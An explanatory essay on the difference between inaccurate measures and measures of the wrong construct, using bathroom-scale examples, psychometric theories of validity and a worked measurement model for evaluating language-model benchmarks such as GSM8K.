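# Construct validity and measurement accuracy: how to tell an inaccurate measure from a measure of the wrong quantity

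## What accuracy and validity mean

Construct validity is the extent to which a test or other measure captures the abstract property its users want to measure, such as intelligence, anxiety or honesty. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for properties that nobody can observe directly. Measurement accuracy is the closeness of a measured value to the true value of the quantity measured. It comes from metrology, the science of measurement, which usually deals with lengths, masses and voltages. People who evaluate AI systems need both ideas because they publish scores for reasoning, coherence and honesty, and a score may be inaccurate or may measure something other than the property it is named after.

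A bathroom scale can illustrate the difference between an inaccurate measure and a measure of the wrong quantity. If the scale reads 2 kg too high, a person who weighs 70 kg sees 72. If the scale is perfect but a fitness app stores its reading as a "body-fat score", the value is correct for weight but is presented as a value of something else. Checking how close the reading is to the person's true weight would reveal the first error, but finding the second requires asking what the score measures. The owner of the faulty scale can correct it by subtracting 2 kg from every reading. No such correction would work for the app, because two people who both weigh 80 kg may carry 12 kg and 30 kg of fat, and any formula that uses only weight would give them the same score.

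### Accuracy, trueness and precision

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the standard vocabulary published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines *measurement accuracy* as the closeness of a measured value to a true value of the *measurand*, which it defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". The third edition introduced the word "intended"; the second edition referred to the particular quantity subject to measurement. The change matters because an instrument can respond to one quantity while its user intends to measure another. For instance, a voltmeter that draws current from a battery measures a lower voltage than the one its user wanted to know.

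We therefore have to specify what is being measured, in this case weight, before we can judge whether 72 is accurate. JCGM's definition also lets us call the app's score a grossly inaccurate value of body fat, since the app claims to report fat. But this description is unhelpful because it would lead an engineer to look for a fault in a scale that is working correctly.

Accuracy has two parts, which ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, the standard numbered ISO 5725, separates. Trueness is the closeness of the average of many results to the true or accepted reference value. Precision is the closeness of the results to each other under stated conditions. Here are five invented readings of the same 70 kg person on two scales:

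| Scale | Readings (kg) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 72.1, 71.9, 72.0, 72.2, 71.8 | 72.0 | 0.16 |
| Jittery | 68.5, 71.5, 69.2, 70.9, 69.9 | 70.0 | 1.2 |

The offset scale gives precise readings that are consistently wrong. The jittery scale is correct on average, but it is so imprecise that any single reading may be off by more than a kilogram.

Writers don't always follow these definitions. ISO notes that "accuracy" once meant only what "trueness" means now, and many scientists still use it that way. JCGM notes in its *measurement precision* entry that people sometimes mistakenly write "precision" when they mean accuracy. JCGM also observes that writers apply "accurate" to a single value, a set of values or an instrument, and that no established method quantifies accuracy in any of these senses. Its components can be quantified, for example imprecision by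 a standard deviation.

Each part has its own kind of error. Systematic error, in JCGM's definition, stays constant over repeated measurements or varies predictably, as the extra 2 kg does. Random error varies unpredictably, as the jitter does. For one person on one scale,

reading = true weight + systematic error + random error.

Averaging reduces only the random error. The average of 25 readings from the jittery scale has a standard deviation of about 0.24 kg (1.2 divided by the square root of 25), but the average of a million readings from the offset scale is still 72 kg.

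Which errors count as random depends on what the experimenter varies. ISO distinguishes repeatability conditions, where every influence on the result stays constant, from reproducibility conditions, where some or all of them vary. Its basic statistical model splits a result into a general mean *m*, a laboratory's own bias *B* and an error *e*. *B* is constant within one laboratory, so it acts as a systematic error there, but it differs between laboratories, so it adds to the imprecision when their results are compared. Similarly, a sloping bathroom floor gives a scale's owner the same error at every weighing, but the error varies from one bathroom to another, so a researcher who collects readings from a hundred bathrooms sees it as noise.

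### Reliability

Psychologists more often report reliability, the share of the variation in scores that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. Written as variances,

reliability = recurring variance / (recurring variance + random variance).

If the jittery scale weighs a crowd of adults whose weights have a standard deviation of 15 kg, its reliability is 225 / (225 + 1.44), or about 0.99. For wrestlers from one weight class, with a standard deviation of 1 kg, it is 1 / (1 + 1.44), or about 0.4. The scale is equally precise in both cases and only the spread of weights differs, so readers can learn little from a reliability figure unless they know which population it describes.

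The 2 kg offset doesn't affect reliability, because adding the same amount to everyone's weight doesn't change the variance. The name given to the quantity doesn't affect reliability either, so the app's body-fat score is exactly as reliable as the weight it copies.

### The reading and the claim

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's indications from measurement outcomes. Indications are properties of the instrument at the end of the process, such as the "72" on a scale's display or the marks on a multiple-choice form. Outcomes are claims about the object, such as "this person weighs 72 kg", usually with a unit and an estimate of uncertainty. An indication and its outcome may concern different kinds of quantity, as JCGM's *indication* entry points out. For example, a spring scale responds to force, and its maker assumes a value for gravity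 to convert force to mass. A scale adjusted at the equator would therefore show a 70 kg person about 0.4 kg too heavy at the North Pole.

A measurement model justifies the step from a reading to a claim. It states, in words or an equation, everything that affects the reading and how. For the spring scale, the model includes the stiffness of the spring, local gravity, the slope of the floor and the person's clothes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of this model-based view stress that the same readings can support different outcomes under different models. In the extreme case of the perfect scale and the app, the same readings justify a claim about weight, because physics connects weight to the spring, but not one about fat, because nothing in the model separates fat from muscle, bone and water.

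### Properties with no reference standard

The owner can discover the 2 kg error by putting a certified 20 kg weight on the scale and seeing that it reads 22 kg. Metrologists depend on such references so heavily that ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), the draft of a fourth edition, defines accuracy and trueness in terms of reference values and treats true values as one special case. Anxiety has no certified reference like the 20 kg weight.

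In the early 1950s, psychologists could validate a test by correlating its scores with an outcome, such as later job performance, or by asking whether its questions sampled a known body of material, such as a school syllabus. Neither method helps much with anxiety or intelligence, because no single outcome defines them and no syllabus lists what they include. A committee of the American Psychological Association worked on this problem from 1950 to 1954, and Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the answer in 1955 in "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests". They proposed that researchers state a theory of how the property relates to other properties and to behaviour, devise measures of the properties in the theory, and test whether those measures relate to one another as the theory predicts. Researchers check a test against these predictions much as they would check a scale against a certified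 weight, but the result is less conclusive because a failed prediction may be due to a bad test or a bad theory. Later writers have disagreed over what "valid" should mean, but the problem that Cronbach and Meehl addressed has stayed the same.

A construct is the abstract property that a measure is meant to capture. For example, reading comprehension is a construct, and the number of right answers on a reading test is a measure of it. A measure can be inaccurate, or it can measure the wrong quantity, and many measures have both problems.

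Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), Stephen Jay Gould discusses American intelligence tests from around the First World War that included questions about baseball. Recent immigrants got these questions wrong and scored lower because they had not lived in the country long.

Construct underrepresentation occurs when a measure fails to cover important parts of the construct. For example, a happiness questionnaire that asks only about work leaves out family, health and the rest of life outside work.

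Good statistical behaviour does not rule out either fault. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the Rasch model, one of the simplest models for calibrating a questionnaire. If *p* is the probability that a person answers an item correctly, the model is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty.

A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one more unit of ability raises the chance to about 73%. If a questionnaire on English comprehension fits this equation well, its designers have evidence that a single number per person accounts for the pattern of answers. But that number could reflect patience with long questionnaires rather than English comprehension. "Ability" is only the designers' label for it, much as "body fat" is the app's label.

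### Why validity is not the absence of systematic error

A measure can have systematic error and still be valid. A bathroom scale that always reads too high, for example, still measures weight. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critique of using language models to score other models' output, treats random error as harming reliability and systematic error as harming validity, following the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. This common pairing makes some sense as a rule of thumb, but validity can't be defined as the absence of systematic error.

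The 2 kg offset is an entirely systematic error, but the scale still measures weight. If the person picks up a 5 kg bag, the reading rises by 5 kg. The scale also ranks people correctly by weight and gets the differences between them right. JCGM notes that a correction can compensate for a known systematic error. Here, subtracting 2 kg from each reading gives everyone's true weight. A boxer who has to weigh in under 70 kg has good reason to complain about the scale's accuracy.

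The error that muscle causes in the app's body-fat score is also systematic, because the same muscular person gets the same inflated score every morning. But its size differs from person to person and depends on something other than fat, so it changes how people rank, and subtracting a constant does not correct it. The rule of thumb is about this kind of systematic error, which is also called construct-irrelevant variance. AI judges can have either kind of error. One that gives every answer half a point too much has an offset, while one that gives extra points for length is partly measuring length. It is harder to determine how much of this contamination a measure can have before it stops measuring its target, and knowing that the error is systematic is not enough to decide.

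### The parts of a benchmark

Most measurements of AI systems are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The phenomenon, or construct, is the property that the benchmark's makers want to learn about. The task is what the model has to do on each item. The metric is the rule that turns the model's outputs into a number.

GSM8K, which researchers at OpenAI released in 2021, is a simple example and is now easy for leading models. Its phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, including 1,319 test problems, that each take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic to solve. The usual metric is the percentage of problems for which the final number in the model's answer matches the answer key.

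Machine-learning researchers call that percentage "accuracy". The word then means something quite different from what it means in metrology, and "share correct" is a safer name. A share correct of 90% is a reading, like the 72 on the display, and one can go on to ask how accurate it is. If the answer key contains mistakes, or if the software that extracts the final number stumbles over "1,200" where the key has "1200", then the model may really have solved 93% of the problems, and the reported 90% is 3 points too low. ("Precision" has a second life in the field as well: in information retrieval it is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant.)

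If the answer key and software were perfect, the 90% would accurately describe the model's performance on those 1,319 problems. But people usually want to measure mathematical reasoning, and as a measure of that, the score can have the same faults as the baseball question and the happiness questionnaire. A model that saw the test problems during training can recall answers without working them out. When it is compared with a model that did not see them, any difference in scores due to recall is construct-irrelevant variance. The test also consists of word problems in elementary arithmetic, with no geometry or proofs, so much of mathematical reasoning would remain untested even if a model worked out every answer correctly.

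## Deciding what is to be measured and what counts as measuring it

Two people can disagree about whether a GSM8K score measures reasoning because they mean different things by "reasoning" or by "measures". Running the model on more problems won't settle either disagreement. Someone who wants to check a measure therefore has to define the property it is meant to measure, then choose a standard of validity.

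### From a word to a score

In 2001, in *Measurement Validity*, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier distinguished four levels that lead from an everyday word to a number. Their discipline has as much trouble with "democracy" as AI research has with "reasoning". The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to the word. The systematized concept is the one meaning that a particular researcher adopts, usually in an explicit definition. The indicator is a procedure for scoring cases, and the scores are its results. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a version of this scheme to generative AI, on the grounds that evaluating such systems is a form of social-science measurement. (They call the third level "measurement instruments" and keep "indicator" for the variables that the instruments record.)

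"Reasoning" might pass through the four levels like this on its way to a GSM8K score:

| Level | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Deduction, planning, weighing evidence, arguing by analogy, proving theorems and anything else people call reasoning |
| Systematized concept | The ability to solve an unfamiliar arithmetic word problem in several steps, each of which follows from the problem or from earlier steps |
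| Indicator | 1,319 word problems, a prompt, software that extracts the final number and a rule that counts matches with the answer key |
| Score | 90% correct |

The definition in the second row leaves out planning, analogy and the weighing of evidence. The indicator omits parts of that definition because it is based only on the final number. A model scores the point even if it makes two mistakes that cancel out or recalls the answer from training.

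Adcock and Collier recommend keeping disputes about concepts separate from disputes about measurement. In their example, an index gives Mexico before 2000 a score of 5 out of 10 for democracy. Someone who objects to the score may think that the index applies its own definition badly, or that the definition is wrong, for instance because it covers elections and ignores social equality. Only the first objection is about measurement. A measure's validity has to be judged against a systematized concept, because judging it against a background concept with five meanings could produce five different answers.

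Wallach and colleagues illustrate the same split with the task of measuring how much text in a system's output demeans social groups. They define such text by linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and add up how often the patterns occur. A disabled reader might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", which is a fault in the concept, while an auditor might find a fault in the instrument, such as a bug that drops one pattern from the total. Engineers can fix the bug by themselves, but the disabled reader can contribute only if the definition is written down, because otherwise she would have to work it out from annotation guidelines and code.

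According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often skip the second level and go straight from the word to the instrument. Among benchmarks for mathematical reasoning, for example, MATH, a set of competition problems, starts from "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, starts from AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Makers of such benchmarks usually indicate whether they care about the final answer, the correctness of each step or the number of redundant steps, but they rarely give a full definition. The people who label the data may then have to supply the missing parts. For StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping, crowdworkers had only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so each had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

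*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks* (2024) helps expose such gaps with a template that phrases every measurement task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. For GSM8K, the amount is the share correct, the concept is multi-step arithmetic reasoning and the instances are a model's answers to the test problems. The population is the easiest part to forget. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Because its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, a model's results may not carry over to problems with larger numbers.

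Writing a good definition is difficult even for people who set out to do it. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) say a systematized concept should have clearly defined components, a connection to something observable, and distinctions fine enough for an instrument to target. They took published accounts of two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, and rewrote them in a structured format. They also had a language model produce two versions of each, one from a single prompt and one through a longer process with simulated experts. One human expert per concept then scored the three versions from 1 to 5. All three versions of hate-based rhetoric got 1 for clarity. The versions of digital empathy got 1, 2 and 4, with the single-prompt version scoring highest. The study is too small to rank the methods, and both experts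 are co-authors of the paper, but it suggests that a detailed specification can leave a careful reader unsure which cases count.

### Definitional uncertainty

Every definition of a quantity leaves some detail unspecified. JCGM's vocabulary calls the resulting part of measurement uncertainty *definitional uncertainty*. It is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity, so a better instrument cannot reduce it.

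Suppose, for example, that a man's systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, is 142 in the clinic, 128 on his sofa that evening and 112 while he sleeps. All three readings may be accurate, because blood pressure changes with posture, stress and time of day. "His blood pressure" could therefore be anything from 112 to 142 until someone says which pressure they mean. A doctor might choose the average over 24 hours, or the average of three readings after five minutes of quiet sitting. Each definition narrows the range, but the two would probably give different numbers, and a more accurate cuff wouldn't help the doctor choose between them. Sechrest (2005) argues that if such a common measure raises questions about what it means, measures in social science raise more serious ones.

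GSM8K has a similar gap. Bean and colleagues note that its problems require arithmetic as well as reasoning, and that its makers gave their own model a calculator. The phrase "multi-step mathematical reasoning" doesn't specify whether a model should have one. If a model solved 88% of the problems without a calculator and 93% with it, both figures could be accurate. To choose between them as a measure of reasoning, someone would have to decide whether mistakes in multiplication count as failures of reasoning.

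Some concepts lose part of their meaning when they are defined more precisely. In their 2014 chapter "Measurement", the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt borrow the term *Ballung* concept, from the German for a cluster, for a concept whose cases resemble one another in various ways without sharing one defining feature. Poverty is an example. An official can define it as income below a certain level, but that definition leaves out debt, illness and bad housing, which are part of what people mean by the word. Cartwright and Runhardt conclude that a single number loses too much of the meaning of such concepts. Researchers can instead report a table of several indicators or use different measures for different purposes.

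Reasoning may well be a concept of this kind. A model that is good at deduction and bad at planning can have the same average score as a model with the opposite strengths, so someone who needs a planner couldn't tell from the average which model to use. In 61.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, the makers treated the property being measured as a composite of several abilities. Bean and colleagues recommend scoring the parts separately, though they accept that a combined score can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

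### Whether the property is a quantity

Assigning numbers to a property does not show that the property comes in amounts. When people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Likewise, raising a benchmark score from 60% to 70% takes the same number of extra correct answers as raising it from 80% to 90%, but the two increases may not represent equal gains in reasoning.

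Physicists and psychologists argued for much of the twentieth century about what counts as measurement. The physicist Norman Campbell held that the basic kind requires a physical operation that works like addition. People can lay rods end to end or heap weights in a pan, but they cannot combine two sensations of loudness this way. Campbell concluded that psychologists had shown only how to order sensations, which did not justify using sums and ratios. The psychologist S. S. Stevens replied by defining measurement much more broadly, as any assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey found a way to keep Campbell's demand for evidence without requiring a physical operation. When two attributes jointly affect a third, as temperature and pressure affect the volume of a gas, certain patterns in the third are enough to justify additive scales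 for the first two. Researchers can look for such patterns in psychological data too.

The psychologist Joel Michell holds that to measure something is to estimate the ratio between two amounts of it, so a researcher first needs evidence that the attribute has amounts with ratios. He complains that researchers rarely establish this. *Validity and Truth*, by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, summarises his more basic objection to IQ scores. Two people can get different questions right and still receive the same IQ, so the scores do not preserve the observed relations between people and, by the strict standard that measurement must represent those relations, they measure nothing.

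In a 2004 reply to Michell, Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh argued that psychologists do test whether an attribute is a quantity when they fit models such as the Rasch model, because these models assume that it is and can fail to match the data. The test covers all of a model's assumptions together, but that is true of most scientific tests. Their reply shows that the assumption can be tested, but a good fit would not confirm it conclusively, since a model with a different assumption may fit the same answers equally well.

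A benchmark's makers can avoid much of this dispute by limiting what they claim. Mari, Maul and colleagues (2016) argue in *Quantities, Quantification, and the Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Measurement* that quantification is neither necessary nor sufficient for measurement. If they are right, a procedure that only sorts models into better and worse reasoners could count as measurement, and a percentage isn't a measurement merely because it is a number. The claim that one model reasons better than another requires only a ranking, while the claim that it reasons twice as well requires meaningful ratios. Averaging a reasoning score with a coding score assumes that a point on one is equivalent to a point on the other.

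### Four standards of validity

People who agree on a definition of reasoning can still disagree about what makes a test of it valid. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the simplest answer, which is that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. The bathroom scale that reads 2 kg too high is valid by this definition, because a heavier person presses harder on the spring and so gets a higher reading.

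Definitions of validity based on correlation accept too many measures as valid. Among children of different ages, height correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, so under such a definition a tape measure would be a slightly valid reading test. *Validity and Truth* observes that if measuring something only meant correlating with it, everything would measure everything else to some extent and all tests would be valid. A causal definition, which requires differences in the quantity being measured to cause differences in the results, excludes the tape measure because learning to read doesn't make a child taller.

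Taken literally, though, the causal definition is met by the body-fat app. Extra fat makes a person heavier, which raises the app's score, so variations in fat cause variations in the score. *Validity and Truth* describes a stricter condition for models with a single latent variable (an unobserved property that explains the answers). Expected scores must rise with that variable and, when it is held fixed, must not depend systematically on anything else. The app fails this condition because muscle also affects its score.

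On the causal view, a test is either valid or not, whatever anyone knows about it. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, points out that a test may therefore be valid before anyone has gathered evidence, or invalid despite evidence that looks strong. Researchers find out whether a test is valid by studying how the attribute produces answers. In one example, children say which way a balance will tip when weights sit at various distances from the centre. Psychologists have theories about the strategies children use at different ages, and these theories predict which items children using each strategy will get wrong. A child who compares only the weights, for instance, will fail items where distance decides the outcome. Hathcoat objects that Borsboom gives few details about how to establish the causal link in general. This would be especially hard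 for designers of AI benchmarks, who seldom have a theory that predicts which wrong answers a poor reasoner will give.

Samuel Messick, whose 1989 chapter "Validity" became the standard account in educational testing, held that tests themselves are neither valid nor invalid. Validity belongs to the interpretations and uses of scores, and it comes in degrees that depend on the supporting evidence and theory. The 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish, takes the same position. The argument for it is that one set of scores can support some claims and not others. Hathcoat imagines 20 questions on statistical hypothesis testing. A teacher who uses them to record what students learned in a course needs little more than a check that the questions match the syllabus. A university that treats the same scores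 as a sign of statistical aptitude, or uses them to place students in programmes, needs much stronger evidence. (Michael Kane later developed this idea into a method for arguing from scores to claims.)

Borsboom and colleagues reply that the word "valid" is redundant in this account, because calling the interpretation "IQ scores measure intelligence" valid only means that it is true. Others have complained that Messick's standard gives test developers no clear point at which to stop collecting evidence. These complaints are reasonable, but the causal definition also has a gap. It treats usefulness and consequences as separate from validity, so it does not address whether a university should use a valid test to select students.

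Borgstede, Buntins and Eggert, in *Clarifying the concept of validity*, think that the dispute rests on a confusion. Nobody can ask whether a test measures what it should until they have defined what it should measure, and in their view theories of measurement offer two ways to do that. On Stevens's view, the procedure defines the attribute. Intelligence is then whatever the intelligence test yields, and every test is valid by definition. On the representational theory of measurement, an attribute is a pattern of observable relations together with a model that maps the pattern onto numbers. For example, if people compare stones on a beam balance and give the heavier of any two stones the larger number, the numbers represent weight. If the model fits the pattern, the test measures the attribute that the model defines, and if it doesn't fit, the test measures nothing. Under either approach,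 a test can't measure the wrong thing well. The only question left is whether the scientific term matches the everyday word, and physicists don't worry that "work" in mechanics has little to do with the everyday meaning of "work".

This view contains some good practical advice about naming measures. If the app renamed its body-fat score "weight", the score would be fine, and a benchmark called "grade-school word problems solved" would attract fewer objections than one called "reasoning". But a user who wanted to know her body fat still wouldn't know it. Her body fat doesn't depend on how the app defines its score, so a procedure can succeed or fail at finding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who take measurable properties to be real make a related objection that if quantities had no values independent of the procedures for measuring them, it would be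 hard to explain what scientists mean by accuracy and error.

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova has argued that validation needs a substantive theory of the construct. "Is Construct Validation Valid?" (2016), which she wrote with Daniel Haybron, argues that psychologists rely on correlations to validate well-being questionnaires and avoid the question of what well-being is. For example, if people's answers to a life-satisfaction questionnaire hardly change when they become seriously ill, the result has two possible interpretations. It may show how well people adapt to illness, if well-being is a person's own judgement of her life, but if well-being includes health, the questionnaire is missing part of it. The correlation is the same in both cases, so the researcher needs a theory of well-being to interpret it.

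Cronbach and Meehl's method also relied on a theory, but Hathcoat reports broad agreement that psychologists have never found the networks of laws it called for. A theory of well-being in Alexandrova's sense could be more modest, but people disagree about what well-being is, and a dispute over a questionnaire can last as long as the dispute over the theory. The same would apply to disputes over benchmarks for reasoning or honesty.

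### One noisy test

Whether a test that responds only slightly to the property counts as measuring it depends on which of the four standards is applied. Suppose that scores on a reasoning test correlate 0.2 with reasoning ability across many AI models. Reasoning then accounts for 4% of the variance in scores (0.2 squared). If the other 96% is normally distributed random noise and two models differ by one standard deviation in reasoning, the better reasoner gets the higher score in about 56% of single comparisons, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Averaging 100 independent runs of each model raises the figure to about 93%.

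Borsboom and colleagues would call the test valid, provided that reasoning exists and produces the small differences in scores. Under their definition, a test is either valid or not, so the noise reduces the test's precision but not its validity. The test also meets the stricter condition from *Validity and Truth*, because only reasoning affects the scores systematically.

Messick would ask what the scores are for. A single run gives almost no support to the claim that one model reasons better than another, so a hospital that chose a model from one run would be choosing nearly at random. The average of 100 runs supports the claim fairly well.

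Borgstede and colleagues hold that the test measures something only if the answers fit a measurement model. If they do, the test measures the ability that the measurement model defines, and people can discuss whether "reasoning" is a good name for it. The name would suit this test, since only reasoning makes one tested model's long-run average differ from another's.

Alexandrova and Haybron could challenge the description of the case. To arrive at the figure of 0.2, someone must already know how well each model reasons. In practice, an evaluator could only compare the test with another test, and a low correlation between the two may mean that either one is bad. Deciding which to trust would take a theory of reasoning.

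Someone checking a benchmark can use the first two standards together. Hathcoat notes that a person who evaluates interpretations, as Messick did, may choose to evaluate Borsboom's, that the attribute causes the variation in scores. For a reasoning benchmark, the evaluator would first ask whether reasoning affects the scores, because otherwise they are not evidence about reasoning, however carefully the claim is worded. The evaluator would then ask whether the scores are good enough for a particular claim or decision. The other two standards are most useful when defining what to measure. Borgstede's argument is a reason to choose a modest name, and Alexandrova's is a reason to explain why the tasks should require the property.

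### What benchmark makers do in practice

Bean and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how often the makers of language-model benchmarks define what they intend to measure and justify how they measure it. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, screened these for relevance and cut them to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers chose 445. On 50 articles that people had labelled, the automatic screening had an F1 score of 84%, which combines the share of relevant articles it kept with the share of kept articles that were relevant. Because the screening made some mistakes, the review may have missed relevant benchmarks.

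One main reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about each article, covering the property, the tasks, the metric and the claims. To check agreement, a second reviewer repeated the work for a random sample of 46 articles. Averaged over 30 multiple-choice questions, their agreement was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects for lucky matches. If a question has *k* possible answers,

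kappa = (share of matching answers − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

A kappa of 0.524 on a yes-or-no question is moderate agreement. It means that two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for two people answering at random. Some disagreements will cancel out in the totals, but the percentages below are less certain than their decimal places suggest.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
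| Articles that define the property they measure | 78.2% |
| Definitions that are contested | 47.8% of those given |
| Articles that offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Articles that use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Bean and colleagues' results section gives the second figure as a share of the definitions, though they call it a share of benchmarks at one point. Multiplying the first two rows shows that about 37% of the articles have a contested definition. About 41% have a widely accepted one, and the remaining 22% have none. A contested definition isn't necessarily a mistake. Anyone who measures harmlessness has to choose among several meanings, and by Adcock and Collier's standard a clear choice is enough to make the question of validity answerable. Having no definition is a worse problem, because readers have nothing to check the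 tasks against.

The 53.4% probably gives too favourable a picture, because it includes any evidence the makers presented, such as the use of real-world tasks or a suggestion that the design better captured what users want. It doesn't show that the evidence was good, or that anyone tested whether the scores respond to the property. The 16.0% concerns accuracy more than validity. The other articles reported differences between models without estimating how much of the difference was noise.

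The review covers peer-reviewed conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and cannot show whether practice has improved since. It treats validity much as Messick did, as the degree to which a score provides evidence for a claim, and assesses GSM8K on that basis. Bean and colleagues judge the benchmark generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions, although models' exposure to the problems in training has probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about citing the same scores as evidence of logical reasoning, and ask for a clearer account of how the two are related.

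## When measurement error makes a measure invalid

A measurement model can provide the clearer account that Bean and colleagues ask for. The simplest one that separates noise from contamination has a construct, one other stable property and random error:

*X* = *a* + *bT* + *cD* + *e*

*X* is the score, *T* is the construct, *D* is another property that stays the same from run to run, and *e* is noise that changes with every run. The constant *a* is the same for every system. One unit of *T* adds *b* to the score, and one unit of *D* adds *c*.

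In an invented example, a reasoning test consists of word problems. *T* is reasoning ability, *D* is familiarity with this style of problem, and *e* comes from the random sampling of words in a language model's answers. *T* and *D* are measured in standard deviations across the systems we want to compare. An average system scores 60%, each standard deviation of reasoning adds 10 points, and each standard deviation of familiarity adds 5. With scores in units of 10 points, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.5.

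### The validity coefficient

The validity coefficient is the correlation between scores and the construct in a given population. To derive it, assume that *T*, *D* and *e* are independent, that *T* and *D* each have a variance of 1, and that *e* has a variance of σ². The constant *a* adds no variance, so the variance of the scores is *b*² + *c*² + σ². Only the term *bT* varies with *T*, so the covariance of *X* and *T* is *b*. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *T* is 1. Therefore

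validity coefficient = *b* / √(*b*² + *c*² + σ²).

Its square is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the construct. Reliability also counts the variance from *D*, because familiarity recurs at every run just as reasoning does:

reliability = (*b*² + *c*²) / (*b*² + *c*² + σ²).

The validity coefficient can therefore never exceed the square root of the reliability, and it equals that square root only when *c* is 0. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on psychological assessment with the same title as Messick's, states the limit more generally. The correlation between two measures can be at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The chapter concludes that a measure can't be more valid than it is reliable. Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, denies that reliability limits validity. The two sides agree on the algebra but define validity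 differently. Under the causal definition, a test in this model is valid if *b* is not 0, and noise doesn't change *b*.

A correlation is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it. If *T*, *D* and *e* are normally distributed and *r* is the validity coefficient, the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen systems is the better reasoner is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π,

with the arcsine in radians. This gives 50% when *r* is 0 and 100% when *r* is 1.

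### What averaging can fix

Suppose the noise on the invented test is as large as the effect of reasoning, so σ is 1. The validity coefficient of a single run is then 1 / √(1 + 0.25 + 1), or 0.67. Averaging *n* runs divides the noise variance by *n* but does not change the effect of familiarity.

| Runs averaged | Validity coefficient | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 73% |
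| 10 | 0.861 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.891 | 85% |
| No limit | 0.894 | 85% |

More runs cannot raise the coefficient above 1 / √1.25, or 0.894, and most of the gain comes from the first ten. An evaluator who stopped at ten runs and rewrote the problems so that familiarity mattered half as much (*c* = 0.25) would reach 0.93, which is higher than unlimited runs of the original test could give.

Using several benchmarks can help more than repeating one. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suggests that many flawed benchmarks for mathematical reasoning should together give a better estimate, by the law of large numbers. In the measurement model, how much this helps depends on whether the benchmarks are affected by the same irrelevant property. If four noise-free benchmarks each have *c* = 0.5 but are affected by different irrelevant properties that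 are unrelated to each other, their average has a coefficient of 0.97. If the same property affects all four, for example because they all use short word problems with a single number as the answer, the coefficient stays at 0.894.

An evaluator can sometimes turn contamination into noise. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' scores. On a test with one fixed wording, the wording's effect on each model's score is the same in every run, so it belongs to *D*. If the evaluator rewords the problems at random before each run, the effect becomes part of *e*, and averaging reduces it.

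### A precise measure of mostly something else

If familiarity now matters twice as much as reasoning (*c* = 2) and the noise almost vanishes (σ = 0.1), reliability is 5 / 5.01, or 0.998, which most test developers would consider excellent. But the validity coefficient is 1 / √5.01, or 0.45. About 80% of the variance in scores comes from familiarity and 20% from reasoning, and the higher-scoring of two systems is the better reasoner only 65% of the time.

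More runs make almost no difference. For example, suppose system A is one standard deviation above average in reasoning and half a standard deviation below average in familiarity. System B is average in reasoning and half a standard deviation above average in familiarity. A's expected score is 60% and B's is 70%, with noise of only 1 point. B will beat A in almost every run, so an evaluator who repeats the test will become increasingly confident that B is better at reasoning, even though A is.

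But the same test measures reasoning ability very well among systems with equal familiarity. The term *cD* no longer varies, so the coefficient becomes 1 / √1.01, or 0.995, and the higher-scoring system is the better reasoner about 97% of the time. If the systems instead have equal reasoning ability and differ in familiarity, the test measures familiarity about as well, with a correlation of 0.999.

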